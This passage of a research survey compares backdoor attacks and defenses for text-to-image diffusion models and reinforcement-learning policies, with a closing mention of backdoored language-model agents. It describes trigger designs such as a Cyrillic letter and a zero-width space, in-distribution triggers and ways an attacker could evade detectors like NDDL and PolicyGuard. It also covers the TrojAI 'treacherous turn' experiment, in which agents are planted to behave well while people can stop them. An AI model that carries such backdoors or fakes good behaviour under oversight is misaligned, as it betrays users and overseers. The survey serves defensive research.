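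An attack's difficulty depends on its target as well as its method. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, BadT2I succeeded 99.6% of the time when it added a patch, 91.3% when it changed the style and 40.3% when it replaced an object. Preservation was above 80% in all three cases. Attacks on vision-language assistants had the same difficulty swapping "car" for "banana", possibly for a similar reason. A patch or style is the same whatever the prompt, but to replace an object the model has to find it and change nothing else.

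### Two graders, two success rates

EvilEdit's success rate is 61.1% when GPT-4o is the grader and 37.1% when a ViT image classifier is. This 24-point difference is larger than the gap between EvilEdit and BadT2I, which scores 40.3% with GPT-4o. Comparing EvilEdit's score from a paper that used the classifier with BadT2I's from a paper that used GPT-4o would therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

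A classifier labels the main object in an image. If the prompt asks for a dog asleep on a sofa and the backdoor replaces the dog with a cat, the classifier may output "sofa", and the attack counts as a failure. GPT-4o is asked directly about the cat. The classifier therefore probably undercounts successes in busy scenes, although GPT-4o could overcount them, for instance by accepting an animal that is half dog and half cat. Lin and colleagues report no comparison with human judges, so it is unclear which grader is more accurate.

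Grading errors matter most for weak attacks. Suppose GPT-4o reports a cat in 5% of the pictures that have none and misses 5% of the real cats. A measured success rate of 61.1% would then correspond to a true rate of (61.1 − 5) / 0.9 = 62.3%. BadT2I's 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.0 would correspond to 3.7%, and more than half of its measured successes would be grading errors. Having GPT-4o grade pictures from an untampered model would show how often it reports a cat that isn't there.

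A commercial grader also makes the scores difficult to reproduce. "GPT-4o" refers to several dated versions, which can answer differently, and *BackdoorDM* doesn't specify which one it used. If OpenAI withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the grading. The NeurIPS 2025 edition of *BackdoorDM* (Lin et al.) describes the method as based on a multimodal large language model in general, so another grader could replace GPT-4o, but the EvilEdit example shows how much that might change the scores. The project's released files include GPT-4o's logs for each method, so others can check its answers. Anyone adding an attack to the table would do best to have one grader mark the old and new pictures together.

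### When the attacker only poisons data

Unlike most of the attacks above, BiBadDiff doesn't require control of training or of the finished weights. The attacker pastes a patch on some training images and gives them the caption of the target class. A model trained on this data tends to draw the patch when a prompt mentions that class.

On realistic prompts, BiBadDiff succeeded 34.1% of the time, compared with 99.6% for BadT2I's patch attack. Their preservation rates were 25.7% and 89.7%, respectively. Control over training is an obvious explanation for the gap, because BadT2I trains the model to keep its old behavior on inputs without the trigger.

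BiBadDiff's clean accuracy was only 19.5%, compared with 84.5% for BadT2I, so the model had largely lost the ability to follow realistic prompts with or without a trigger. Demonstrations of this attack usually train on a classification dataset with captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name. A model tuned on such captions may do well on short prompts and badly on longer ones. The low attack success rate therefore reflects a damaged model as much as a weak backdoor, and it is little evidence of what the same poison would do in a large, varied training set.

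Results on simple prompts can overstate how well an attack works. If every test prompt is "a photo of a dog", an attack that would wipe out the rest of a longer prompt looks perfect, because there is nothing besides the dog to preserve. *PEPPER* (2025), which proposes a defense, also observes that backdoors in text-to-image models become less effective when the input is long and rich in meaning. If so, a success rate measured on short prompts is closer to a maximum than to what users would experience.

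### Reconstructing a noise trigger

*BackdoorDM* reports its defense results in an appendix, and they cover only two of the five target types, fixed images and replaced objects. It is unclear how well the four defenses would work against patches, added objects and changes of style.

Elijah and TERD, the two defenses against noise triggers, both use trigger inversion. Diffusion models have no classes to search one by one, as Neural Cleanse does, so Elijah looks for a shift in the noise. Adding the trigger to the noise shifts a backdoored model's first prediction in a predictable way, so a defender can search for a pattern with this effect without knowing the target image. If images generated from noise containing the recovered pattern are nearly identical, the model is probably backdoored. The defender then fine-tunes it to treat such noise like any other noise. According to *BadBlocks*, Elijah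 was the first defense built for diffusion models, and it can mitigate BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion.

TERD starts from the general form of the mixture, with one factor each for the image, the noise and the trigger. After reconstructing a trigger, it measures how far the resulting noise is from ordinary noise, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. When a trigger only shifts the noise, the formula is simple:

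KL divergence = (sum of the squared shifts) / 2

A trigger that shifts 200 values by 1 has a divergence of 100, while one that shifts the same values by 0.1 has a divergence of 1. The search should find almost no shift in a clean model, so a fainter trigger makes a backdoored model harder to distinguish from a clean one. Similarly, a backdoored classifier can fall below Neural Cleanse's threshold.

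Elijah and TERD both depend on the trigger being a pattern of numbers that a search can adjust gradually. The words in a prompt can't be adjusted this way, because there is no halfway point between "beautiful" and "cool", so a defender would have to try combinations of words. Because both methods look for a trigger in the noise, they can't find one in RickRolling, EvilEdit and the other attacks that leave the noise unchanged.

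### When the words all look at the same place

T2IShield was the first defense against prompt triggers. It uses the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word affects each part of the picture. The maps for different words normally differ, but a trigger can make them resemble each other, which T2IShield calls assimilation. Suppose a picture has four regions, and the maps for "dog" and "ball" are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). Each map is at a distance of 0.42 from their average, (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). If a trigger changes the maps to (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the distance falls to 0.05. T2IShield flags prompts whose maps are too similar, searches the prompt for the word responsible, and edits the model so that this word has no effect.

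Visualizations in *BackdoorDM* show assimilation for fixed-image targets but not for replaced objects. This makes sense because "dog" and "ball" no longer have places of their own when the model draws the same cartoon for every prompt. If it only turns the dog into a cat, the ball stays where it was and the map for "dog" covers the cat. The attacks with the best preservation rates therefore change the maps least.

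In the appendix results, T2IShield's reductions in attack success and clean accuracy equal the original rates, so both fall to zero. The defense stops every attack, but the defended model no longer follows ordinary prompts either. A detector that blocked every prompt would produce the same figures. Reporting only the drop in attack success would have made T2IShield look like a perfect defense.

The fourth defense, textual perturbation, alters the prompt before the model processes it, for example by swapping words for synonyms or changing individual characters. It needs no access to the model's internals. Converting every letter to the Latin alphabet would remove RickRolling's Cyrillic "o", and deleting invisible characters would remove BadT2I's zero-width space. Triggers that are ordinary words are harder to remove, because the attacker may also have changed the meaning of neighboring words.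 *PEPPER* finds that backdoors withstand simple synonym replacement, so it rewrites the prompt more thoroughly, using words that are further away in meaning but describe something that looks similar, such as "beige beverage" for "latte". The resulting image may not quite match what the user asked for, so a fair test has to include prompts without a trigger and check how many of their details survive the rewriting.

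### Defenses since BackdoorDM

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) groups defenses for text-to-image models by whether they act during training, on the finished model or on each input. Much of the recent work is in the last group. UFID compares generated images and needs no access to the model's internals. It relies on triggered prompts producing unusually similar images, so it suits detecting fixed-image attacks and RickRolling. An object-replacement attack with a high preservation rate should be harder for it to detect, since the images still vary with the prompt. NaviT2I measures how much each word changes neuron activity. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* strengthens or weakens cross-attention and observes how the model responds, similar to how the SCALE-UP detector amplifies images and sounds. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) checks whether the predicted noise is consistent over time and also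 tries to repair the model.

Li and colleagues object that most such detectors look for one particular symptom, which the next attack may not have. Their alternative, NDDL, learns how drawing normally proceeds and flags whatever departs from it. It needs access to the model's internals and a limited set of harmless prompts, and it works as follows:

1. At each denoising step, it summarizes the attention maps, the partly drawn picture and the predicted noise in a short list of numbers, such as how concentrated the attention is.
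2. A small network, trained only on harmless prompts, predicts how these numbers will change by the next step.
3. For a new prompt, NDDL measures the error of each prediction, averages the errors over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score.
4. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds the mean for harmless prompts by a chosen number of standard deviations.

The windows keep a brief disturbance from being averaged out. Suppose harmless prompts have an average error of 0.10 and the threshold is 0.16. If a trigger raises the error to 0.40 for five of 50 steps, the average over all steps is only 0.13, so the prompt would pass. The window containing those five steps scores 0.40, which is above the threshold.

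Li and colleagues also prove a bound. If the network's error during normal generation is at most η, and the backdoor shifts a step by δ, the error at that step is at least δ − η. Normal and backdoored errors therefore can't overlap when δ is more than 2η. The proof doesn't rule out overlap for smaller shifts, so an attacker could try to spread the change over many steps in small amounts. The proof also assumes that a backdoor disturbs normal generation at all. Measurements on several attacks support this assumption, but it seems least certain for an attack like EvilEdit, which makes the model draw an ordinary cat.

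To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning and checks how far the score falls. If the prompt scores 0.40 and the median score after replacing "beautiful" is 0.12, the drop of 0.28 makes "beautiful" a likely trigger. A 12-word prompt with five substitutes per word takes 60 extra runs of the model, so this would be practical only for prompts a service had already flagged.

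The tests use 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack, sampled from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users. They cover five attacks, including two from 2026, and include models that use a transformer instead of the network design in older Stable Diffusion versions. Li and colleagues report that NDDL detects and locates triggers effectively across these attacks. But half the inputs are triggered, as in the DEFUSE tests on image encoders, so false alarms would be a bigger problem in real use, where triggers are rare.

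None of these studies provides a new common suite, and each uses its own attacks, triggers and prompts. *BadBlocks* lists other settings that researchers have barely examined, such as ControlNet (which guides image generation with a sketch or pose) and adapters (small add-on files that users download to change a model's style or subject). MasqLoRA, one of the attacks in the NDDL tests, hides its backdoor in such an adapter. Researchers have also begun to study backdoors in diffusion models that write text. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports cutting attack success from over 90% to typically under 5%.

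## Reinforcement-learning policies

A policy is a network that takes in an observation, such as the screen of a video game, and outputs an action, such as "move left". Each action changes the next observation, whereas a caption or picture is finished once the model produces it, so a tester can judge it on its own. An episode is one complete run, such as a game from start to end. The environment gives rewards during the episode, and their total is the return. Reinforcement learning runs the policy for many episodes and adjusts its weights to increase the return.

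Reinforcement learning has no labels to falsify, so attackers usually change the rewards. They train the policy in two versions of the environment, one normal and one that contains the trigger and rewards the wrong behavior. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley et al., 2025) reports that in some cases changing the rewards is enough, and the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the observations.

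The trigger and the harm can occur at different times. In an early experiment reported in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), the trigger appeared at one random step. The rewards followed the user's goal before that step and the attacker's goal from then on. A policy trained this way can behave normally for most of an episode, then switch to the attacker's goal after the trigger appears once and pursue it until the end. If the trigger disappears after one step, the policy needs some form of memory to keep pursuing that goal.

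### Counting actions or counting return

Two measures of attack success are common, and an attack can succeed on one while failing on the other. The first is the share of triggered steps on which the policy takes the attacker's action, which is the closest equivalent to a classifier's attack success rate. The second is how far the return falls when the trigger is present.

In one example game, an agent crosses a grid to a goal square and dies if it enters lava. If it reaches the goal at step t, its return is 1 − 0.9 × t / T, where T is the maximum number of steps. Otherwise, its return is 0. If T is 400 and the agent normally needs 20 steps, its normal return is 0.955.

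- The attacker's action is "turn left", and the trigger appears on 20 steps. The policy turns left on 19 of them, so the action-based success rate is 95%. The agent spins on the spot, needs one more turn to face the right way, and reaches the goal at step 40. Its return is 0.91, a loss of about 5%.
- The attacker's action is "forward", and the trigger appears on 20 steps when lava is directly ahead. The policy turns away 19 times and moves forward once. The action-based success rate is 5%, but the agent dies and its return is 0.

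The action-based rate also needs a baseline. With only three possible actions, a clean policy will sometimes turn left anyway.

Results from Atari video games show a similar gap. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) compared targeted attacks, which make the policy take a chosen action, with untargeted ones, which are meant only to disrupt its play. In Breakout, the average return fell from 445 to 33 under a targeted attack and to 213 under an untargeted one. In Seaquest, it fell from 1,663 to 141 and 717, respectively. Disrupted actions are sometimes harmless or even correct, so an untargeted backdoor could do less damage even if it activated just as reliably.

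### Earlier attacks, from pixels to opponents

The best-known attack on Atari policies, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), resembles BadNets. *TrojDRL* reports that poisoning as little as 0.025% of training steps was enough to plant a backdoor. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of the screen.

TrojDRL has a strong version, which relies on control of training, and a weak version, which relies only on poisoning the environment. Yu and colleagues found the weak version slightly more harmful in all four games. In Breakout, the triggered return was 29 for the weak version and 33 for the strong one. Data poisoning did as much damage as training control, at least for a visible patch.

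An attacker often can't edit a policy's observations but can act in the same environment. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used two-player games between simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a few steps. Wang and colleagues trained one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible. They then recorded games in which the victim switched from the winning policy to the losing one when it saw the trigger, and trained a single network with memory to imitate the recordings. Losing quickly matters because the network gradually forgets the trigger.

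The table shows how often the backdoored policy won, tied and lost, in percent.

| Game | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged bodies | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 |
| Run to Goal, human-like bodies | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9 / 0.0 / 50.1 | 17.0 / 0.0 / 83.0 |
| Sumo | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 |

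Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raised the victim's losing rate by 4 to 33 points. This range excludes the second row, where the losing rate fell by 31 points because most games ended in a tie. The attacker wins only when the victim loses, so in this game the trigger hurt an attacker who wanted to win, though it would be a success for one who only wanted to stop the victim from winning.

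The study's benign baseline is a game between two normal agents. A better control would be a clean victim facing an opponent that stands still. The victim would probably win more often than usual because the opponent is wasting time. If so, the table understates the backdoor's effect.

This attack needs far more poisoned data than a patch attack does. In the four-legged version of Run to Goal, the triggered victim won 44.2% of games at a 10% poison rate and 26.0% at a 40% rate. Longer triggers worked better. The victim won 40.9% of games when the opponent stood still for five steps and 5.0% when it stood still for 100, though a pause that long is easier to notice.

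Fine-tuning on 1,000 normal episodes only partly repaired these policies. In the four-legged game, it raised the victim's win rate after the trigger from 23.8% to 39.0%, but in the human-like game the rate fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. Another 500 rounds of training changed little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy doesn't learn to ignore the trigger because it rarely occurs in normal play.

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a dataset of recorded experience without interacting with the environment during training. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2024) poisons such datasets so that the policy chooses low-reward actions when an observation contains the trigger. This attack is the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning to poisoning an image classifier through doctored pictures on the internet.

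### Newer attacks and real sensors

Many defenses check for suspicious rewards, so Q-Inception, a 2025 attack, keeps its reward changes within fixed bounds. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues) studies attacks on individual components and on already trained policies, which would bypass checks on the training process.

A trigger can also be a single sensor reading. In *Angel or Demon* (2026), one trigger makes a lander's force sensor read 0, so the policy gets wrong information about whether the left leg has touched the ground. Another makes a walking robot's motion sensor show its body rotating at top speed.

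Real robots usually combine several sensors, and an attacker may control only some of them. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tests an attacker who can change what a TurtleBot3 robot's camera sees but not its other readings. Fixed triggers often failed, so success in a simulator can overstate how well they work on a real robot. The proposed attack, DGBA, uses an image generator to produce varied triggers and poisons only the states in which the choice of action matters most. On the real robot, it consistently did better than earlier attacks.

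### Triggers made of ordinary states

An in-distribution trigger is an arrangement that the environment can produce by itself. A patch on a game screen, by contrast, never occurs in normal play, and outside a simulator the attacker would have to insert it between the sensor and the network. Ashcraft and Karra introduced attacks with in-distribution triggers in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) and suspected that they would be harder to detect.

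Ashcraft and colleagues built four environments for studying such attacks, three of them in a simple grid world called MiniGrid. In LavaWorld, the agent must find the gap in a line of lava, seeing only the 7-by-7 area in front of it. The trigger multiplies or shifts every number in the observation, which can't happen naturally, so this environment serves as a comparison. The other two use in-distribution triggers:

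- Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten lava squares at random. The trigger is five of them in the shape of a cross, and the backdoored agent should walk into one of those five.
- Colorful Memory shows the agent an object, then makes it choose the matching one at the end of a corridor. The walls have random colors, and the trigger is a particular sequence of colors on 3, 9 or 12 wall squares. The backdoored agent should pick the wrong object.

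In the fourth environment, a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, a simulated car has to reach a green target and avoid a red hazard while blocks wander around it. When two of the blocks move to either side of the car, they trigger the backdoor and the car drives to the hazard. An attacker could reproduce this trigger on a real road with two other vehicles, without access to the car's electronics.

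For the grid worlds, Ashcraft and colleagues ran eight clean and two poisoned copies of the environment in parallel, so about 20% of the training experience was poisoned. The table gives success rates in percent. When the trigger is present, success means that the policy does what the attacker wants.

| Environment | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Untampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
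| LavaWorld | 98 to 99 | 98 | Not measured |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100 | 93 | 23 to 25 |
| Colorful Memory | 100 | 100 | 2 to 5 |

There is no reason to expect an untampered agent in Randomized LavaWorld to enter lava in a quarter of episodes, so the 25% figure probably comes from the scoring. If the agent reaches the goal without ever seeing the trigger, a cross, normal behavior is correct and counts as a success. If this also happens in 25% of episodes for backdoored agents, then 68 of their 93 points come from the other 75%, and the attack works about 91% of the time when the agent sees the trigger.

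Ashcraft and colleagues report these rates only for agents that succeeded at least 90% of the time in Randomized LavaWorld and 100% of the time in Colorful Memory. Most agents trained in Randomized LavaWorld never reached the 90% threshold. The table therefore doesn't give the chance that a single attempt will work, though this may not matter to an attacker who can train repeatedly and keep the best result.

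Backdoors with in-distribution triggers also activated by mistake. Agents in Colorful Memory often chose the wrong object when the wall colors merely resembled the trigger. To reduce this, Ashcraft and colleagues replaced four of the eight clean environments with near misses, in which a few squares of the trigger had the wrong color and the agent still had to choose the correct object.

A smaller trigger is more likely to be discovered by accident. With six colors, nine squares have 6⁹ = 10,077,696 possible patterns, so a tester will almost certainly never see the trigger. Three squares have only 216 possible patterns, so a tester who ran 1,000 ordinary episodes would see the trigger between four and five times on average and could notice the failures.

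### TrojAI's contest rounds

The reinforcement-learning part of TrojAI, the US government program behind the contest platform, used the same environments. NIST released LavaWorld agents in July 2023 as part of its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, and Randomized LavaWorld agents in August. A known percentage of the agents in each training set had a backdoor with a known trigger, and contestants had to build software to identify the backdoored ones. For the August round, Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that contestants would at first receive a single example, with more to follow in stages.

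These rounds and the four environments are the nearest equivalents to *BackdoorBench* for policies. They let different groups test detectors on the same agents, but they don't compare attacks under a common poison budget. The published reward formula contradicts the accompanying text and needs correcting before reuse. According to the text, a poisoned agent earns a reward for entering lava and nothing at the goal. The printed formula instead gives nothing for lava and a reward at the goal that increases with the time taken.

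*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on long-delayed harm. In a "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues its own goal once they can't. The TrojAI team built simple environments that rewarded such a turn, but no agent learned one from ordinary training. The team could easily plant similar behavior by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples.

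### Why anomaly detection struggles

A defender could try to detect the trigger before the policy acts on it. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) points out that a trigger is by definition an outlier, since it shouldn't occur without the attacker. But the defender doesn't know what to look for, and almost everything in a complex environment is rare.

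In Colorful Memory, any particular coloring of nine wall squares has a probability of 1 in 10,077,696, and the trigger is as likely as any other. A detector that flagged every pattern it had never seen would therefore flag nearly every episode. In LavaWorld, by contrast, shifting all the numbers by 100 takes them outside their normal range of 0 to 10, so a simple range check would catch it.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis look for triggers in the activity of the policy's neurons instead of in the observation, because an ordinary-looking state may still produce unusual activity inside the network if it activates a backdoor. According to Yu and colleagues, this method can detect well-hidden triggers while the policy is running but doesn't stop the harmful actions.

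### Image defenses applied to policies

Yu and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, STRIP and the newer trigger inversion method FeatureRE by treating each observation as an input image. SHINE, designed for reinforcement learning, reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the policy. Each cell in the table gives the result without and with the trigger. The first three columns show average returns on Atari games under TrojDRL. The last column shows the win rate, in percent, of a team trained with the QMIX method, under an attack with a texture as the trigger.

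| Defense | Breakout | Space Invaders | Pong | Team game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 / 33 | 722 / 114 | 16.9 / 2.1 | 99.1 / 21.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 / 23 | 318 / 397 | 3.4 / 0.1 | 98.8 / 25.9 |
| FeatureRE | 450 / 31 | 742 / 510 | 7.3 / 4.9 | 98.8 / 33.2 |
| STRIP | 477 / 445 | 707 / 796 | 15.2 / 15.6 | 87.1 / 85.3 |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 880 / 952 | 18.2 / 17.9 | 98.7 / 98.6 |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 775 / 783 | 18.5 / 18.2 | 98.5 / 96.9 |

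In Breakout, Neural Cleanse cut the normal return almost in half and left the triggered return lower than with no defense. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results of Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE to inaccurate trigger reconstructions. STRIP did far better. *TrojDRL* concluded in 2019 that defenses for classifiers were ineffective in reinforcement learning, and these results support that conclusion for Neural Cleanse but not for STRIP. However, STRIP only flags inputs, so its returns also depend on which action the tester substitutes when an input is flagged.

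A patch on an Atari screen is the trigger most like those STRIP was designed to detect. Yu and colleagues report no results for STRIP, Neural Cleanse or FeatureRE in the two-player games, where the trigger is an opponent's movement and there is no patch to blend or reconstruct.

### Watching the actions

BehaviorGuard ignores the observation and watches the policy's action probabilities. For each step, it computes a drift score:

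drift = ½ × Σ ((probability of action k − its usual average) / its usual standard deviation)²

Suppose a game has three actions with average probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a drift of ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the drift is ½ × (36 + 12.25 + 6.25), or about 27.

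A decisive moment in normal play, such as a ball about to pass the paddle, can also produce a high score. BehaviorGuard therefore activates only after five consecutive steps exceed a threshold that 5% of clean steps exceed. If steps were independent, this would happen in clean play about three times in ten million, but neighboring steps are similar, so the true rate is higher. Once active, BehaviorGuard replaces each action with a reference action half the time.

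Yu and colleagues report false alarm rates for the two-player games. With the threshold set so that 1% of clean episodes raised an alarm, BehaviorGuard detected between 88% and 92% of the triggered ones. It reached this rate only with an extra score for how quickly the pattern of drift changes, and detected about half with the basic scores alone.

BehaviorGuard had a clearer advantage over other defenses against attacks like Q-Inception, with limited changes to the rewards. Yu and colleagues measure recovery as the share of the lost return that a defense restores, so 1 means the return matches that of clean play. SHINE scored 0.72 and BehaviorGuard 1.09. The researchers say that SHINE struggles with triggers made of movements in the two-player games, but its winning rate in You Shall Not Pass was 47.2%, against BehaviorGuard's 47.8%. The difference in speed is more convincing, since their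 test took 35 minutes with BehaviorGuard and almost seven hours with SHINE.

With the trigger present, BehaviorGuard's return in Breakout is 518, higher than the original policy's 445 in normal play. This is odd because the method overrides the policy with a list of actions, one for each step number, regardless of what is on the screen. The list may work because an Atari game without added randomness responds identically to the same moves. A robot in a changing environment would have no such list. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need recalibration when conditions change, and they haven't tested it against an attacker who tries to keep the drift low.

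### Judging one step at a time

A defense that waits too long can't prevent the harm. Guo and Huang (2026) found in *PolicyGuard* that backdoored policies typically fail only after at least seven harmful steps in a row in Atari games and ten in MuJoCo games. BehaviorGuard's five-step wait leaves little time to intervene, and SHINE can identify the triggered steps only after a whole episode.

PolicyGuard gives a verdict at every step. It first runs the policy for 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reports the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is higher for situations and actions unlike those in the clean episodes. Because the model takes complete episodes as input, PolicyGuard joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded episodes and averages the uncertainty over many combinations.

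Guo and Huang tested it on the first four steps after the trigger. The table gives the percentage chance that each detector ranks a triggered step as more suspicious than a normal one. In the hard-coded attacks, an "if" statement switches to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears. A dash means the method was not tested on that attack.

| Detector | Patch, learned | Opponent, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent, hard-coded |
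|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 71.4 | – | 50.0 | – |
| STRIP | 90.0 | – | 48.2 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 84.1 | – | 47.6 | – |
| SHINE | 81.9 | 79.6 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| PolicyGuard | 85.6 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 87.8 |

STRIP does much better than Neural Cleanse against learned patches, as Yu and colleagues also found. All three image defenses perform no better than chance against hard-coded backdoors. Guo and Huang explain that optimization-based defenses exploit learning, which these backdoors don't involve. STRIP doesn't use optimization, so it more likely fails because blending a triggered input with others changes the patch, which then no longer matches the "if" statement's condition. Wang and colleagues had rejected hard-coded backdoors in 2021 because anyone who read the program would see them, so these backdoors are a fair test only when the defender can't inspect the policy.

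PolicyGuard's false alarms would be a problem in practice. It caught 75.3% of triggered steps against Q-Inception in Pong, but wrongly flagged 10.1% of normal ones. If errors at different steps were independent, it would almost certainly flag at least one of four triggered steps, but it would also raise an alarm in about 35% of normal four-step stretches. A clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action after an alarm, but doing that 20 times per episode could cause more harm than the backdoor.

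The timing of the trigger may also make the detector look better than it is. The trigger had a 20% chance of starting at each step, so in about nine out of ten episodes it started within the first ten steps. If the normal steps came from all parts of an episode, some of the difference in uncertainty could reflect the difference between early and late play. Comparing triggered and normal steps from the same point in the game would rule this out.

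Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows about the defense and adjusts the harmful actions until their uncertainty looks normal. In two MuJoCo games, the policy didn't learn this backdoor at poison rates up to 40%. At higher rates the backdoor worked, but the policy won fewer normal games and its uncertainty rose again. All the tests took place in simulators. Detection became much worse when random noise in the observations exceeded a moderate level, and real sensors might well be that noisy.

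### Agents that plan or follow instructions

Some newer agents choose actions with a learned model of the world or with a language model. *TrojanWorld* (2026) attacks world-model agents by steering their predictions. BadAgent plants backdoors in language-model agents, and BEAT uses visual triggers against robots controlled by vision-language models. Success is harder to define for these agents than in Pong, because a long task such as booking a trip has no running score, and one harmful action may matter more than whether the agent finishes the task.
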